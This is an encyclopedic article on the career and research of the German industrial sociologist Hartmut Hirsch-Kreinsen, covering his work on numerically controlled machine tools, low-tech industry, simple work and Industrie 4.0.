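# Hartmut Hirsch-Kreinsen: career and work of a German sociologist of industrial work

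## Career from Darmstadt to Munich and Dortmund

Hartmut Hirsch-Kreinsen (born 1948) is a German sociologist of industrial work. He held the chair of economic and industrial sociology at TU Dortmund, a technical university in the Ruhr, from 1997 to 2015, and he still publishes as a research fellow there. His field, industrial sociology, is a distinct branch of sociology in Germany and covers work, technology, management and labour relations in companies. People read him mostly on how far a new technology determines the work around it, a question he has asked about computer-controlled machine tools, the networked factory and, lately, artificial intelligence. His usual answer is that it determines less than its promoters expect, since companies tend to fit it into the organisation they already have.

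### Darmstadt

According to the Social Research Centre Dortmund's *Curriculum Vitae*, Hirsch-Kreinsen took a combined degree in business administration and engineering at TH Darmstadt, now TU Darmstadt, in 1976. He was a research associate at its Institute of Sociology from 1978 to 1984. His 1983 doctoral thesis was an empirical study of companies that had begun to organise production with computer systems, and he published it as a book in 1984.

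The early articles in TU Dortmund's *Ausgewählte Publikationen* (2024), a list of his selected publications, address readers in industry and the trade unions. In 1982 he wrote about computerised production control for the journal of REFA, the German work-study association. In 1983 he wrote about agency workers in mechanical engineering for a journal close to the trade unions, and in 1985, with Joachim Bergmann, about computer-controlled machines for a workshop trade magazine. In 1986, after leaving Darmstadt, he published a book on the same machines with Bergmann, Roland Springer and Harald Wolf.

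### The institute in Munich

From 1985 to 1997 he was a research associate at the Institute for Social Science Research in Munich (ISF München). Altmann, Köhler and Meil (1992), in *Technology and Work in German Industry*, describe the institute as an independent non-profit body, founded in 1965 and funded mainly by project contracts. Federal ministries commissioned much of its applied research. It conducted its basic research largely through a University of Munich special research unit on the development of work. In the early 1990s it had more than 25 researchers, mostly sociologists and economists, often with a second degree in a subject such as law or engineering.

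Their standard method was the company case study. A team went into a plant with several, mostly qualitative instruments and did not fix in advance which departments, people and data to include or how long to stay. Altmann and colleagues concede that results from a handful of plants are hard to generalise. To address this, they moved back and forth between cases and theory, revising the theory as the cases came in.

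Burkart Lutz (born 1925), one of the ISF's founders, was its best-known figure. Bernhard Schäfers described his career in a speech published in the Schader-Stiftung's *Schaderpreis 1997* (1998). Lutz started in 1951 at the research institute of the German trade union federation and worked as a freelance industrial sociologist from 1954 to 1964. He never held a regular chair, but his colleagues elected him head of the German Sociological Association, which he led from 1983 to 1986, and both employers and unions asked for his advice.

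In the 1970s the federal government ran a large programme to make working life more humane, and officials wanted sociologists to go into plants and carry out what their textbooks supposedly recommended. Lutz refused, and his critics accused him of shirking. He replied that sociologists have few ready-made solutions and that their real skill is diagnosis. Soon afterwards he and his colleague Rainer Schultz-Wild accompanied a company that was installing a flexible manufacturing system, a set of machine tools under common computer control. They pointed out problems the managers had not yet noticed, told them they would have to find a solution, and offered to think it through with them. Lutz was proud that the head of the company later thanked him by letter, though the letter is weak evidence of what the sociologists changed. The principle was shared across the ISF. Altmann and colleagues also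 say that its members should explain to decision-makers the conditions and side-effects of their actions, and leave intervention to them.

### The company-centred approach

Lutz, Günter Bechtle and Norbert Altmann, who was the institute's research director by 1992, developed the ISF's theory, the company-centred approach (*Betriebsansatz*). Its founding texts are *Betrieb, Technik, Arbeit* (Altmann, Bechtle and Lutz 1978) and *Betrieb als Strategie* ("the company as strategy", Bechtle 1980). The three argue that one cannot infer the future of work from machines or from capital's general interest in cheap and obedient labour, because companies mediate the effects of both. Managers face particular markets, laws and supplies of skilled people, and try to keep some room for manoeuvre against all of these. They can use new machines, a different organisation or different staffing to do so, and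 can partly substitute one for another.

When a workshop buys a computer-controlled lathe, either the operator or a planning office can write the program that steers it. On the Munich view, both arrangements can be profitable, and the choice depends on things like the size of the workshop's batches, the skilled workers it can find and the departments it already has. If the technology alone determined the work, every workshop with that lathe would divide the job in the same way. Every workshop would sooner or later move the programming to a planning office if capital alone determined it, because an operator with less skill costs less and is easier to control.

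The approach therefore explains well why similar companies use the same equipment differently. It is weaker on where industrial work as a whole is heading, because a theory in which every company has its own strategy is compatible with almost any overall trend.

The ISF's second idea, systemic rationalisation, dealt with part of that problem. Rationalisation in this literature means reorganising production to yield more or cost less. Engineers had earlier focused on the individual worker, timing movements, splitting up the task and mechanising what they could. Systemic rationalisation reorganises the whole chain from supplier to customer and uses information technology to tie the separate plants into one process. In *Industriesoziologie in den 90ern* ("Industrial sociology in the 1990s"), Hirsch-Kreinsen (2000) explains that how a company reorganises depends on its place in the chain and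 on what it can add to the productivity of the whole, so the forms of work vary a great deal. He cites Bechtle and Lutz, who in 1989 had called rationalisation after Taylorism (the minute division of tasks that goes back to the American engineer Frederick Taylor) "indeterminate".

The idea is also somewhat hard to reconcile with the company-centred approach, because a small supplier whose biggest customer dictates prices and delivery times has less of a strategy of its own. Capital, or at least the stronger company, again becomes an outside force.

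### Work with Lutz, and the habilitation

Hirsch-Kreinsen's work with Lutz followed two lines, one of which was the origin of production technology. In 1987 they published an article in an engineering journal on the social influences on manufacturing technology. Two years later, Lutz and Klaus Düll edited a volume that included Hirsch-Kreinsen's long comparison of numerical control (the steering of machine tools by coded programs) in the United States and West Germany. The subject remained associated with Lutz. In October 1995, as the special research unit in Munich was winding up, its members held a colloquium on how technology comes about and what that means for industrial work. According to *Die Autonomisierung der Entwicklung von Produktionstechnik gegenüber der industriellen Praxis* (Bieber 1997), one of the colloquium's two aims was to honour Lutz.

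The other line was industrial policy. From 1994, with support from the federal research ministry, Lutz led a circle of scholars and practitioners on the future strategy of German industry. In 1996 Lutz, Hirsch-Kreinsen and a third editor published a book on the challenges for German industry in the 21st century. A year later Hirsch-Kreinsen and E. Merz contributed a chapter on organisation and cooperation to a volume Lutz edited on the circle's theme.

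He kept much of the Munich approach. His CV still lists companies' innovation strategies, and their interplay with the development of society, as his main focus. The theories it says he draws on are mostly institutional: research on national systems of innovation and comparisons between types of capitalism. So he continued to study companies, but increasingly drew his explanations from the institutions around them.

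The comparison of numerical control became his habilitation, the qualification German universities traditionally require of candidates for a chair. He took it at Darmstadt although he was working in Munich. His CV dates it to 1994, while his page at the Social Research Center Dortmund, *Prof. Dr. Hartmut Hirsch-Kreinsen*, gives 1993, the year the book on the subject came out.

### Dortmund and the state of the discipline

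He moved to the Dortmund chair in 1997. He headed the industrial sociology section of the German Sociological Association in 1996/97 and again in 2006/2008. Between those terms, he published several works about the discipline.

The working paper of 2000 is the most detailed. Hirsch-Kreinsen starts from the end of Fordism, the sociological term for the mass production and stable institutions of the post-war boom. His colleagues called what came next "post-Fordist" production, but in his view they could not yet say precisely what it was. The tendency that stood out to him was that companies were adjusting labour ever more directly to the market, whereas earlier they had adjusted it mainly to the needs of production.

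Many companies had by then broken themselves up into profit centres and supplier networks. Hirsch-Kreinsen disagreed with much of the literature, which saw this as a departure from both hierarchy and market. He argued that once every unit keeps its own accounts, management can compare costs and set real or simulated prices between units, which lets it enforce its economic aims far more effectively. But the units also have to cooperate, and constant competition erodes the trust they need to do so. Companies therefore often swing back from decentralisation to central control, and he thought clear forecasts were hardly possible.

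He also drew on research by Christoph Deutschmann and colleagues about managers and their models. According to this research, managers follow concepts that everybody around them accepts, such as lean production, and "rationalisation myths" shape much of what they do. Reorganisation therefore doesn't move steadily towards a technical or economic optimum. This differs somewhat from the view that a company follows its own strategy, and he returned to the idea much later, when he wrote about the promises behind artificial intelligence.

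Group work, in which a team plans and carries out a larger task by itself, was the test case on the shop floor. Many sociologists had hoped that it would end alienated labour. Hirsch-Kreinsen compared this hope with the research. Group work had not spread far. Teams with wide autonomy faced new pressures, often because management gave them too few people, and car makers were reducing their teams' autonomy by standardising tasks. Michael Schumann, a leading industrial sociologist from Göttingen, saw this standardisation as a return to a slightly loosened Taylorism that would waste workers' knowledge. Springer, the co-author from the Darmstadt years, thought that standards can relieve people and so release their creativity, as long as the team writes them itself, and research from American car plants gave his view some support. Hirsch-Kreinsen did not decide between them, but he noted that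 the dispute concerned an assumption critical industrial sociology had always made, that only open work with a lot of autonomy can be free of alienation.

He took a firmer view of the "labour entrepreneur" (*Arbeitskraftunternehmer*), the term Günter Voß and Hans Pongratz had proposed in 1998 for a new type of employee who controls and organises their own labour as if it were a business. He thought the concept fitted highly qualified people in software and multimedia, who have the resources to shape their own working lives, but blurred the difference between them and day labourers, whose numbers he expected to grow in household and personal services.

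He reported what he called a surprising finding about works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees inside German companies. Management drew them into its plans as "co-managers" while pressing them for concessions in the name of saving jobs. Many councils accepted the loss of standards they had fought for over years, and some actively supported it. He supposed they could do so because they still spoke for the majority of the workforce.

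The paper ends with a list of gaps in industrial sociology. Researchers in the field knew little about office and knowledge work, had hardly asked which products companies make and why, and could not explain what was driving market pressure into the workplace. Hirsch-Kreinsen suspected the international financial markets but admitted that there were only initial conjectures about the mechanism. From 2010 he published several articles on finance and innovation.

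### The quarrel over a crisis

In 2000 he asked, in the title of a piece for a special issue of the review journal *Soziologische Revue*, whether industrial sociology was now beyond its "golden age". In 2003 he published "Renaissance der Industriesoziologie?" in the forum of the German Sociological Association. The question mark fits his view in 2000 that the field's old subjects had become urgent again while much of its settled knowledge had come into doubt.

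Others were gloomier about the field, and Martens (2008) reviews the dispute in *Industriesoziologie. Ende der Debatte heißt nicht Ende der Krise* ("The end of the debate is not the end of the crisis"). Schumann had opened it in his farewell lecture of 2002, when he recalled the 1970s as a time when the field had real authority in public debate. He wanted to regain that authority with better theory in the tradition of Marx. In *Von der Krise, dem Elend und dem Ende der Arbeits- und Industriesoziologie* (2004), Kühl observed that such complaints are almost as old as the field. He too found its theory wanting, but looked for the remedy mainly in functionalist systems theory. Jürgens argued in *Perspektiverweiterung statt Kriseninszenierung* (2005) that the crisis was largely staged, though she did think the field looked too narrowly at paid employment. Minssen went furthest in the other direction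 in *Crisis? What Crisis?* (2006). He argued that industrial sociologists should settle for middle-range theories and drop the ambition to supply a theory of society, because that ambition no longer fits and makes their actual research look worse than it is.

By 2008 the profession regarded the matter as closed, but Helmut Martens, also a sociologist in Dortmund, disagreed. He granted that the field was secure in the universities but replied that this did not show whether anyone outside listened. In the 1950s and again around 1970, industrial sociologists had worked on what looked like the central conflict of society, and the subject itself had brought them attention, which it no longer did. Government programmes for research on work were losing importance, and politicians of nearly all parties held that any job is better than none. The field's close links to trade unions and social democratic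 reformers had partly broken off. Martens also criticised the research itself. He argued that his colleagues studied institutions and how they adapt, but rarely what working people do, and so were badly placed to notice new resistance such as the strike of young hospital doctors.

Martens did not expect a grand theory to repair this. He wanted research across disciplines, and lasting alliances with people outside the universities.

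Minssen and Martens were partly measuring different things. A discipline can lose its public while keeping its chairs, journals and a busy section, so evidence that it still has these does not refute the claim that it has lost its public. Martens offers a plausible history but no measure of the field's influence over time, and some of the golden age may be nostalgia, as Minssen suspected. Hirsch-Kreinsen chaired the section in the years when the quarrel ended, and his career is relevant to both arguments. He published in engineering journals and sat on government committees, which is close to what Martens was asking for. Yet his partners before 2013 were mainly ministries and engineers, and he joined an advisory council of the metalworkers' union only in 2015.

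### Teaching, visits and advice

Hirsch-Kreinsen also steered his teaching towards technology and innovation. In *Neuer Master-Studiengang an der TU Dortmund*, Hirsch-Kreinsen (2011) presented a master's programme in social-science innovation research that began in the winter term of 2011/12. Its premise was that lasting innovation requires an understanding of economic, political and social factors as well as scientific and technical knowledge. All students took training in research methods and three core modules, which linked innovation to technology, the economy and knowledge. They could spend two months on a research placement in a company, an association or an institute and base their thesis on it. He expected graduates to go into research, technology management, innovation policy or consulting. He also wrote a textbook of economic and industrial sociology (second edition, 2009) and is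 one of the four editors of the field's current dictionary (third edition, 2023).

His CV from the Social Research Centre Dortmund lists six stays abroad, each dated to a single month. During his Munich years he visited the University of Wisconsin in Madison in May 1991, while he was comparing American and German machine tools, and the Swedish institute for the working environment in Stockholm in September 1994. He was later a visiting professor in Lublin and Moscow in 2010, in Astana in 2011 and in Auckland in March 2015.

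Before 2013 he advised mostly on manufacturing. From 2000 to 2011 he belonged to a strategic planning body for manufacturing technology at the Federal Ministry of Education and Research, and until 2004 to a second one there on innovation. He took part in the federal initiative "Partner for Innovation" in 2004/05. At the German Engineering Association he sat on the committee for technology and the economy and chaired its working group on innovation networks from 2001 to 2004. He was also a member of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia's working group on technology assessment from 1997 to 2003. In 2010 he and the production engineer Engelbert Westkämper wrote in *Die Zeit* and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* in praise of the factory and of production technology. From 2013 he turned to advising on Industrie 4.0, the German programme for digitally networked factories.

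He retired from the chair in 2015 and stayed on as senior research professor until 2020. According to *Prof. em. Dr. Hartmut Hirsch-Kreinsen*, a short biography from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, TU Dortmund also commissioned him to research the digitalisation of work. Since 2021 he has been a research fellow at the university's Social Research Centre Dortmund, where he sat on the board from 2009 to 2013. As a fellow, he has mainly studied why artificial intelligence is booming, partly on a commission from his old institute in Munich.

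## Research on machine tools, low-tech industry and simple work

Until about 2014, Hirsch-Kreinsen based his research on the view that companies, institutions and interests shape a technology, both when engineers develop it and when a factory puts it to use. On this view, as in the company-centred approach of his Munich institute, the same machine can be combined with different kinds of work. He defended this view against two theories that were popular when he began.

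Technological determinists hold that technology develops by its own logic and that society has to adapt to it. Social scientists gave up this view at the end of the 1980s, according to Dolata and Werle's *Gesellschaft und die Macht der Technik* ("Society and the power of technology", 2007). The other theory came from the American and British debate on control at work. Harry Braverman and others argued that management uses new machines mainly to control workers and to do without their skill. The American historian David Noble applied this argument to machine tools in *Forces of Production* (1984).

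Under both theories, German metalworkers had the same poor prospects. Older automatic machines took so long to reset that they were economical only for large series, and skilled workers had therefore kept their place in companies that made single pieces or small batches. A numerically controlled machine can be reset with just a new program, but somebody has to write it in advance, apparently away from the machine. Hirsch-Kreinsen (2004) recalls in *Nationale Entwicklungspfade der Fertigungstechnik* ("National development paths of manufacturing technology") that sociologists feared planners would take over the thinking and low-skilled people would merely watch the machines.

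### Production control, CNC and computer-integrated production

In his doctoral thesis, published as *Organisation mit EDV* ("Organisation with data processing", 1984), he studied the conditions under which mechanical engineering companies used computer systems for production control, and the consequences. These systems schedule which order goes to which machine and when. Scheduling matters to the argument about control because a company can use it to take decisions away from foremen and workers without changing any machines.

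With Bergmann, Springer and Wolf, he then studied how mechanical engineering companies introduced CNC machines, in *Rationalisierung, Technisierung und Kontrolle des Arbeitsprozesses* (1986) ("Rationalisation, mechanisation and control of the labour process"). Earlier controls read the program from a punched tape, which nobody could alter at the machine. A CNC control has its own computer and memory, so a worker can change the program at the machine if the company allows it. Hirsch-Kreinsen later cited the book, together with a 1973 study by Rainer Schultz-Wild and Friedrich Weltz, as evidence that companies combined numerical control with very different forms of work organisation. Judging by their titles in TU Dortmund's list, his 1985 article with Bergmann and a 1987 article with Wolf looked for the reasons in the interests of the people inside the company. On this reading, managers in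 the same company can want different things. A head of planning may want to keep the programming in his office, while a workshop manager wants it done next to the lathe.

In *Zwischen Programmlogik und Materialgefühl* ("Between program logic and a feel for the material"), Fritz Böhle and Brigitte Milkau, who also published with the ISF, report that mostly skilled workers ran the CNC machines, although programming in the workshop was still relatively rare. Not everything in machining can be planned, so the machines still needed people with the almost instinctive sense of material and machine that workers normally acquire on conventional equipment. This need, rather than workshop programming, was often why the worst fears of deskilling did not come true.

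The next study, *Einstieg in die rechnerintegrierte Produktion* ("The move into computer-integrated production") by Hirsch-Kreinsen, Schultz-Wild and colleagues (1990), examined companies that were linking design, planning and machining by computer, known as computer-integrated manufacturing (CIM). It rejected both researchers' long-held assumption that CIM would deskill workers across the board and the more recent assumption, shared by many, that it would raise skills across the board. The study described alternative paths in mechanical engineering, ranging from a new Taylorism with deskilled jobs to innovative production based on skilled work, and concluded that it was undecided which would prevail. Installing such a system brings together technical, economic, social and political conditions that often conflict.

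This is a weak forecast because hardly any outcome could refute it, but it had a practical use, because if the outcome is open, engineers and managers can influence it. In the same year, Hirsch-Kreinsen, Köhler and colleagues (1990) wrote an expert report on the technical preconditions for skilled production work in computer-integrated manufacturing. The report was part of a project on "anthropocentric" production systems, which engineers design around people.

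### Numerical control in the United States and West Germany

In *NC-Entwicklung als gesellschaftlicher Prozess* ("The development of NC as a social process", 1993), Hirsch-Kreinsen asked why engineers had built the machines the way they did. He compared the two countries from the late 1940s to the mid-1980s, using the technical and historical literature and more than 30 long interviews with first-generation experts. In spring 1991 he also spent many hours in Michigan with John T. Parsons and Frank Stulen, who are generally regarded as the inventors of the technology. He distinguished the designs by whether a worker could program the control directly in the workshop or the company needed an elaborate programming system in an office.

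Numerical control replaces the operator's hands on the wheels and levers of a machine tool. The dimensions in a drawing define how the tool has to move relative to the workpiece. Somebody codes them as a program, and the control turns the program into commands for the machine. Parsons needed such a system towards the end of the Second World War, when his company made helicopter rotor blades, whose templates took a lot of handwork. He had the idea of using Stulen's computer to punch coordinates onto cards that would steer a machine tool. By 1948 he had a concept for a milling machine. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed it further and in 1952 presented a machine that could follow a path in three axes, using a program written elsewhere and stored on punched tape.

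The first users were aircraft and arms manufacturers, who had to mill surfaces curved in three dimensions. Programs for such parts were long and mathematically difficult, so programming became a separate job done elsewhere. Hirsch-Kreinsen describes how this division became entrenched in his English chapter for the volume by Altmann and colleagues. From the mid-1950s, American developers worked on APT (Automatically Programmed Tools), a programming system that needed a mainframe and, in its early stages, programmers with mathematical skills. Machine operators could change little in the finished program. Some later controls let them vary the feed and cutting speed, which helped with jobs that nobody could fully program in advance.

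West German developers began some years later and took the American machines as their model, but soon went their own way. They lacked the know-how for complex path controls and wanted to sell to all sorts of metalworking companies, so they started with simpler controls, which moved the tool to a point or along a line, and put more effort into choosing tools, feeds and speeds for different materials. EXAPT, a German programming language of 1965/66, kept the formal basis of APT and added this knowledge of machining. In principle an office still wrote the programs, but by the early 1960s AEG and Philips sold controls with switches and keys for entering data by hand instead of by tape. Over the next two decades manufacturers gave even their complex controls functions for changing and extending a program at the machine.

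Some German manufacturers went further and built controls that skilled workers could program themselves, with the office's involvement optional or ruled out entirely. In the 1950s they experimented with playback, in which the machine records a worker's movements on the first part and then repeats them. Controls with dials and plug boards followed in the 1960s. The breakthrough came with microprocessors. Many of the experts thought that a lathe Gildemeister launched in 1975/76 won acceptance for the idea. By the early 1980s a worker could write a program in a dialogue with the control, and somewhat later he could also watch a simulation of the cut on the screen before making it.

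American engineers tried playback as early as the mid-1940s, with almost no success. American manufacturers could buy the same microprocessors in the 1970s, but many offered easy programming at the machine only around 1980, under pressure from Japanese and European competitors, and still treated it as a supplement to programming in the office. This is probably the study's best single piece of evidence against technological determinism, because manufacturers built different machines from the same components.

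#### Why the paths diverged

Hirsch-Kreinsen explains the difference first by who developed the technology. In the United States, the Department of Defense paid for development, a few large institutes such as MIT did the research, and big arms and aircraft companies were the customers. Cost hardly mattered, and computer scientists and theoretically trained engineers could pursue the most complete automation possible. Parsons, who ran a factory, called the Air Force programmes "a monstrous technological boondoggle". There are also signs of a military motive. Plants could send their tapes to one another, so the country could expand arms production in a crisis without finding skilled machinists.

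In West Germany, machine tool builders of all sizes had the most influence. They worked closely with university and Fraunhofer institutes, and trade associations regularly brought builders and researchers together. Government research policy supported the industry as it was and set few goals. The developers therefore had to sell on an ordinary market, where customers asked about cost and reliability.

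He attributes these groups to differences in industrial structure. American metal companies mostly produced in series for a large home market, with semi-skilled workers and a strict hierarchy, and ambitious engineers avoided the shop floor. German mechanical engineering companies made small batches to customers' orders, exported much of their output, and could hire skilled workers from the vocational training system. Even the usual German controls were often too rigid for them. Machines that workers could program sold extremely well from the mid-1970s, when a crisis increased the need for both low costs and flexibility.

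Hirsch-Kreinsen accepts Noble's claims that technical alternatives existed, that the choice between them was social, and that the American developers had an ideology of control. But he objects that Noble took the American setting for granted. German managers also believed in Taylorism well into the 1980s, yet their suppliers built machines that left more to the worker, so a general wish for control can't explain the difference. This objection seems right, but it doesn't show that the wish for control was unimportant in the United States, where the money and workforce needed to fulfill it were available.

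The comparison covers only two countries, which differed in almost everything Hirsch-Kreinsen considers relevant, so it can't show how much each condition contributed. German aircraft and arms companies did use systems bought from the United States or modelled on American ones, which is some evidence that the kind of customer mattered more than nationality. A determinist could point to the late 1980s, when American manufacturers were moving towards workshop programming and the paths began to converge. Hirsch-Kreinsen replies that the better path emerges only afterwards, from the conditions in which companies develop and use it, and that these conditions can change.

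Dolata and Werle think that many researchers who rejected technological determinism slid into social determinism and overlooked how technology affects society once it exists. Hirsch-Kreinsen's own account partly supports them. He writes that the early American machines led to a division of labour "strongly determined by technology", because a worker could not have programmed them even if his employer had wanted him to. The claim that one machine permits several kinds of work therefore fits the flexible German controls much better than the American machines of the 1950s.

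### Low-tech industry

From the early 2000s Hirsch-Kreinsen applied the same interest in practical knowledge to industries that do hardly any research. Statisticians sort industries by R&D intensity, which is spending on research and development as a share of turnover or of the value of production. In his chapter for Dolata and Werle's volume he gives the usual limits:

| Spending on research and development | Category |
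|---|---|
| More than 5% | High-tech |
| 3% to 5% | Medium-high-tech |
| 0.9% to 3% | Medium-low-tech |
| Less than 0.9% | Low-tech |

Hirsch-Kreinsen treats all industries with an R&D intensity below 3% as one sector, which includes food, paper, printing, furniture, household appliances, foundries and plastic goods. According to figures published in 2005, this sector accounted for more than 60% of manufacturing employment, both in Germany and on average across a number of OECD countries.

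*Low-Tech Industries and the Knowledge Economy* (2003), by Hirsch-Kreinsen, Jacobson and two colleagues, disputes the case for concentrating on high technology. Supporters of that case regard high-tech industries as the bearers of the knowledge economy. They want Europe to focus on fields such as information technology, biotechnology and professional services, and they expect mature industries to move to poorer countries anyway. The paper calls this view seriously mistaken and replies that low- and medium-tech activities make up around 97% of the whole economy. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the category includes everything that is not research-intensive, and a sector's size does not show what public money would achieve there.

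The paper was the first product of PILOT ("Policy and Innovation in Low-Tech"), a project the European Union funded until the end of 2005. The project's final report, *Policy and Innovation in Low-Tech* (European Commission, 2006), lists Hirsch-Kreinsen and Gerd Bender in Dortmund as coordinators. Their partners included a labour institute in Bologna, the Jagiellonian University in Kraków and Dublin City University, where the economist David Jacobson worked. Hirsch-Kreinsen, Jacobson and Robertson summarised the results in *Low-Tech Industries* (2006), and Hirsch-Kreinsen and Jacobson also edited two books on the subject, in 2005 and 2008.

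Between mid-2003 and mid-2004 the team carried out case studies in 43 companies in nine EU countries. Nearly all had between 50 and about 500 employees. More than half were metalworking companies, and the others made food, textiles, paper or wood products. Some companies improved an existing product in small steps, by changing a material or a component. Others concentrated on the market, with fashionable design, brands, extra services or quick responses to customers. A third group kept refining its production process.

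Hirsch-Kreinsen says that none of this is peculiar to low-tech companies, but he finds that they go about it differently. They improve components or recombine existing ones into a new design, which he calls architectural innovation, and they seldom move beyond the technology they know. Their knowledge comes mainly from practice, as foremen, technicians and skilled workers learn where a process fails and how to fix it. They depend on outsiders for the rest. When such a company buys a new production line, it also gets the engineering science behind it, but its own people have to know what was wrong with the old line and adapt the new one to their product.

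Machine makers benefit in return, because sales to low-tech customers pay for their research and the customers' demands influence what they develop next, for instance in papermaking and woodworking machinery. Hirsch-Kreinsen concludes that low-tech companies help advance high technology. Yet national programmes mostly supported research or were too general to fit low-tech companies' needs, and the European programmes since the early 1980s concentrated even more on research and high technology. Hirsch-Kreinsen (2015) still described criticism of this policy as the main motive for research on low-tech industry.

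Supporters of high-tech policy can also use his finding to argue that if low-tech companies depend partly on machines and materials that others have researched, spending on that research helps them too. The PILOT team also found companies under heavy pressure from low-cost competitors, and old industrial districts in danger of eroding. SSTI, an American organisation for technology-based economic development, lists two of the project's main results as the findings that most growth and employment in OECD countries still came from low- and medium-tech industries, and that significant innovation can happen without any formal R&D. The case studies are good evidence for the second result, but they cannot show how common such innovation is, or whether a euro of support would do more in a foundry than in a biotechnology company.

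### Simple work

The low-tech studies also led Hirsch-Kreinsen to semi-skilled workers, who were absent from his account of German machine tools. In most of the 43 companies, a few managers and experts held the knowledge that mattered for innovation, while the majority of employees were more or less semi-skilled. This hardly fits the usual picture of German industry, with skilled workers, long-term employment and demanding products.

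He studied such jobs with Jörg Abel, his co-editor on a 2007 volume about low-tech companies, and Peter Ittermann. They called these jobs simple work (*Einfacharbeit*), meaning work that needs no vocational training and that people can learn in a short induction. The three published a first article, "Made simple in Germany?", in 2009 and a book on the structure, spread and prospects of simple work in industry in 2014. In 2011, Hirsch-Kreinsen and Heiner Minssen edited a journal issue on simple work, which they called a neglected sector of research on work.

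Many simple jobs remain even in a country with high wages, so companies do not always replace them with machines or move them abroad. Hirsch-Kreinsen again bases his explanation on companies' aims, and he regards their innovation strategies as one of the main reasons low-skilled work exists. A company that depends on changing its products quickly needs workers it can move between tasks at short notice. Semi-skilled workers suit it, and it has few problems finding or training them. Some customers also expect overnight delivery, which favours a plant nearby.

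Low-tech industries do not always rely on simple work, however. Paper mills count as low-tech, but their plants are expensive, every stoppage costs a lot, and they need qualified people who can act on their own before a fault occurs. The figure of more than 60% for low-tech employment therefore does not measure how many industrial jobs are simple.

The flexibility that keeps these jobs in Germany also has disadvantages for the workers. Hirsch-Kreinsen noted in 2007 that it quickly conflicts with the standard rules of German working life. In 2013 he, Ittermann and Abel described co-determination, the employees' right to a say in company decisions, as a "grey area" in simple work. He nevertheless defended the jobs, and in August 2011 he told readers of *Die Zeit* that the country needed simple workers too.

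## Industrie 4.0 and the design of industrial work

In 2011 a group of German computer scientists, engineers and company representatives launched Industrie 4.0. They wanted digitally networked factories in which production largely controls and optimises itself. In *Wandel von Produktionsarbeit* ("The transformation of production work"), Hirsch-Kreinsen (2014) describes a project in which each workpiece carries its own manufacturing data and software, which guide it from machine to machine without a central plan. Supporters called this the fourth industrial revolution, after steam power, electric mass production and the computer.

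Hirsch-Kreinsen had encountered similar hopes in the 1980s, when he studied computer-integrated manufacturing (CIM). TU Dortmund's publication list includes a September 2013 article in the engineers' newspaper *VDI nachrichten* whose title calls the factory without people an illusion. A year later he repeated that full automation was unrealistic for technical and economic reasons.

By then he was also advising the programme he doubted. According to his CV from the Social Research Centre Dortmund, he has sat on the scientific advisory committee of the Plattform Industrie 4.0, the programme's coordinating body, since 2013. In 2015 he joined the council on the future of work at IG Metall, the metalworkers' union. In North Rhine-Westphalia he sat on the board of the state government's alliance for "economy and work 4.0" in 2016/17 and on the board of the FGW, a research institute in Düsseldorf,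 from 2016 to 2019. The imprint of Kopp's *Industrie 4.0 und soziale Innovation* lists him as the FGW board member responsible for the digitalisation of work.

Both state posts have ended. The CV gives no end date for the other two, but it is undated and mentions nothing later than 2021, so he may have left either since.

### Polarised organisation and swarm

In 2014 there were hardly any networked factories to study, so Hirsch-Kreinsen reviewed older research on automation and a few new studies, which disagreed even about the same workers. Researchers working for the German parliament's technology assessment office expected intelligent systems to take over much of what skilled workers did, such as routine monitoring and simple machine operation. But they also expected skilled workers to plan and coordinate more on their own, because production would become more complex and computers would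 move decisions to the shop floor.

He paid particular attention to breakdowns in automated plants. Operators in a control room can no longer feel vibrations or smell a fault, and they have had little practice because the plant usually runs by itself. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described this in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". A company that automates more may therefore depend more on experienced people when something fails.

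He described two extreme forms that work could take. In a polarised organisation, some employees do simple tasks under narrow instructions, highly qualified specialists handle planning and faults, and the skilled workers in between have a smaller role. A swarm organisation is a loose network of qualified employees with no fixed individual tasks. Management sets the goals and ground rules, and the team decides who does what as problems come up. In a policy brief, *Welche Auswirkungen hat „Industrie 4.0“ auf die Arbeitswelt?* (2014) ("What effects will Industrie 4.0 have on the world of work?"), he presented the two as alternatives that people could choose between.

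By 2016 he had added that he thought the outcome would depend on how systems were designed and introduced. Engineers can automate everything they are able to and leave people the remaining tasks, or they can divide the tasks according to what people and machines each do well. A company then has to adapt the system to its existing machines and databases, and during that time managers, technicians and works councils can still change the plan. He expected most companies to end up somewhere between the extremes.

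The best-known forecast of the time was much gloomier. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated that computers could take over about 47% of American jobs within a decade or two. They rated whole occupations, whereas Holger Bonin and colleagues looked at the tasks people do in those occupations and put the share of jobs at high risk at 9% in the United States and 12% in Germany. Hirsch-Kreinsen pointed out that such figures measure what machines could do, and that a company may not find it worthwhile to automate a task even if it can.

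Henning Kagermann, one of the founders of Industrie 4.0, expected all work to improve, with machine operators becoming decision-makers and coordinators. The Boston Consulting Group predicted that growth from Industrie 4.0 would add about 390,000 jobs in German manufacturing between 2015 and 2025. Hirsch-Kreinsen thought that upgrading was possible but that the technology did not guarantee it. By 2026 he was writing about relocated production and lost jobs.

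His position has the same weakness as his earlier work on CIM, because almost any result fits a range from polarisation to the swarm. He was more specific about the speed of change, predicting in 2016 that the new systems would have a limited spread in the medium term, led by innovative mid-sized companies. He expected large-series producers such as carmakers to hold back because they already had highly productive plants to protect.

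### The Dortmund group

Hirsch-Kreinsen did much of the research behind these views with colleagues. He worked with Peter Ittermann, his co-author on simple work, and Jonathan Niehaus on a study commissioned by IG Metall and the Hans Böckler Foundation, the research arm of the German trade unions. In *Arbeiten in der Industrie 4.0* ("Working in Industrie 4.0"), Ittermann, Niehaus and Hirsch-Kreinsen (2015) surveyed research projects, model factories and studies of future work. They found few concrete empirical results. Most of the literature consisted of expert opinion and statements about trends, and it supported both polarisation and general upgrading. They also questioned calling Industrie 4.0 a revolution, because earlier industrial revolutions had changed skills, labour markets and social relations as well as machines.

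The sponsors had an interest in the subject. In the foreword, Constanze Kurz of IG Metall and Marc Schietinger of the foundation wrote that the union had helped bring questions of work into a debate that had been purely about engineering. The authors nevertheless left the contradictions in the research unresolved.

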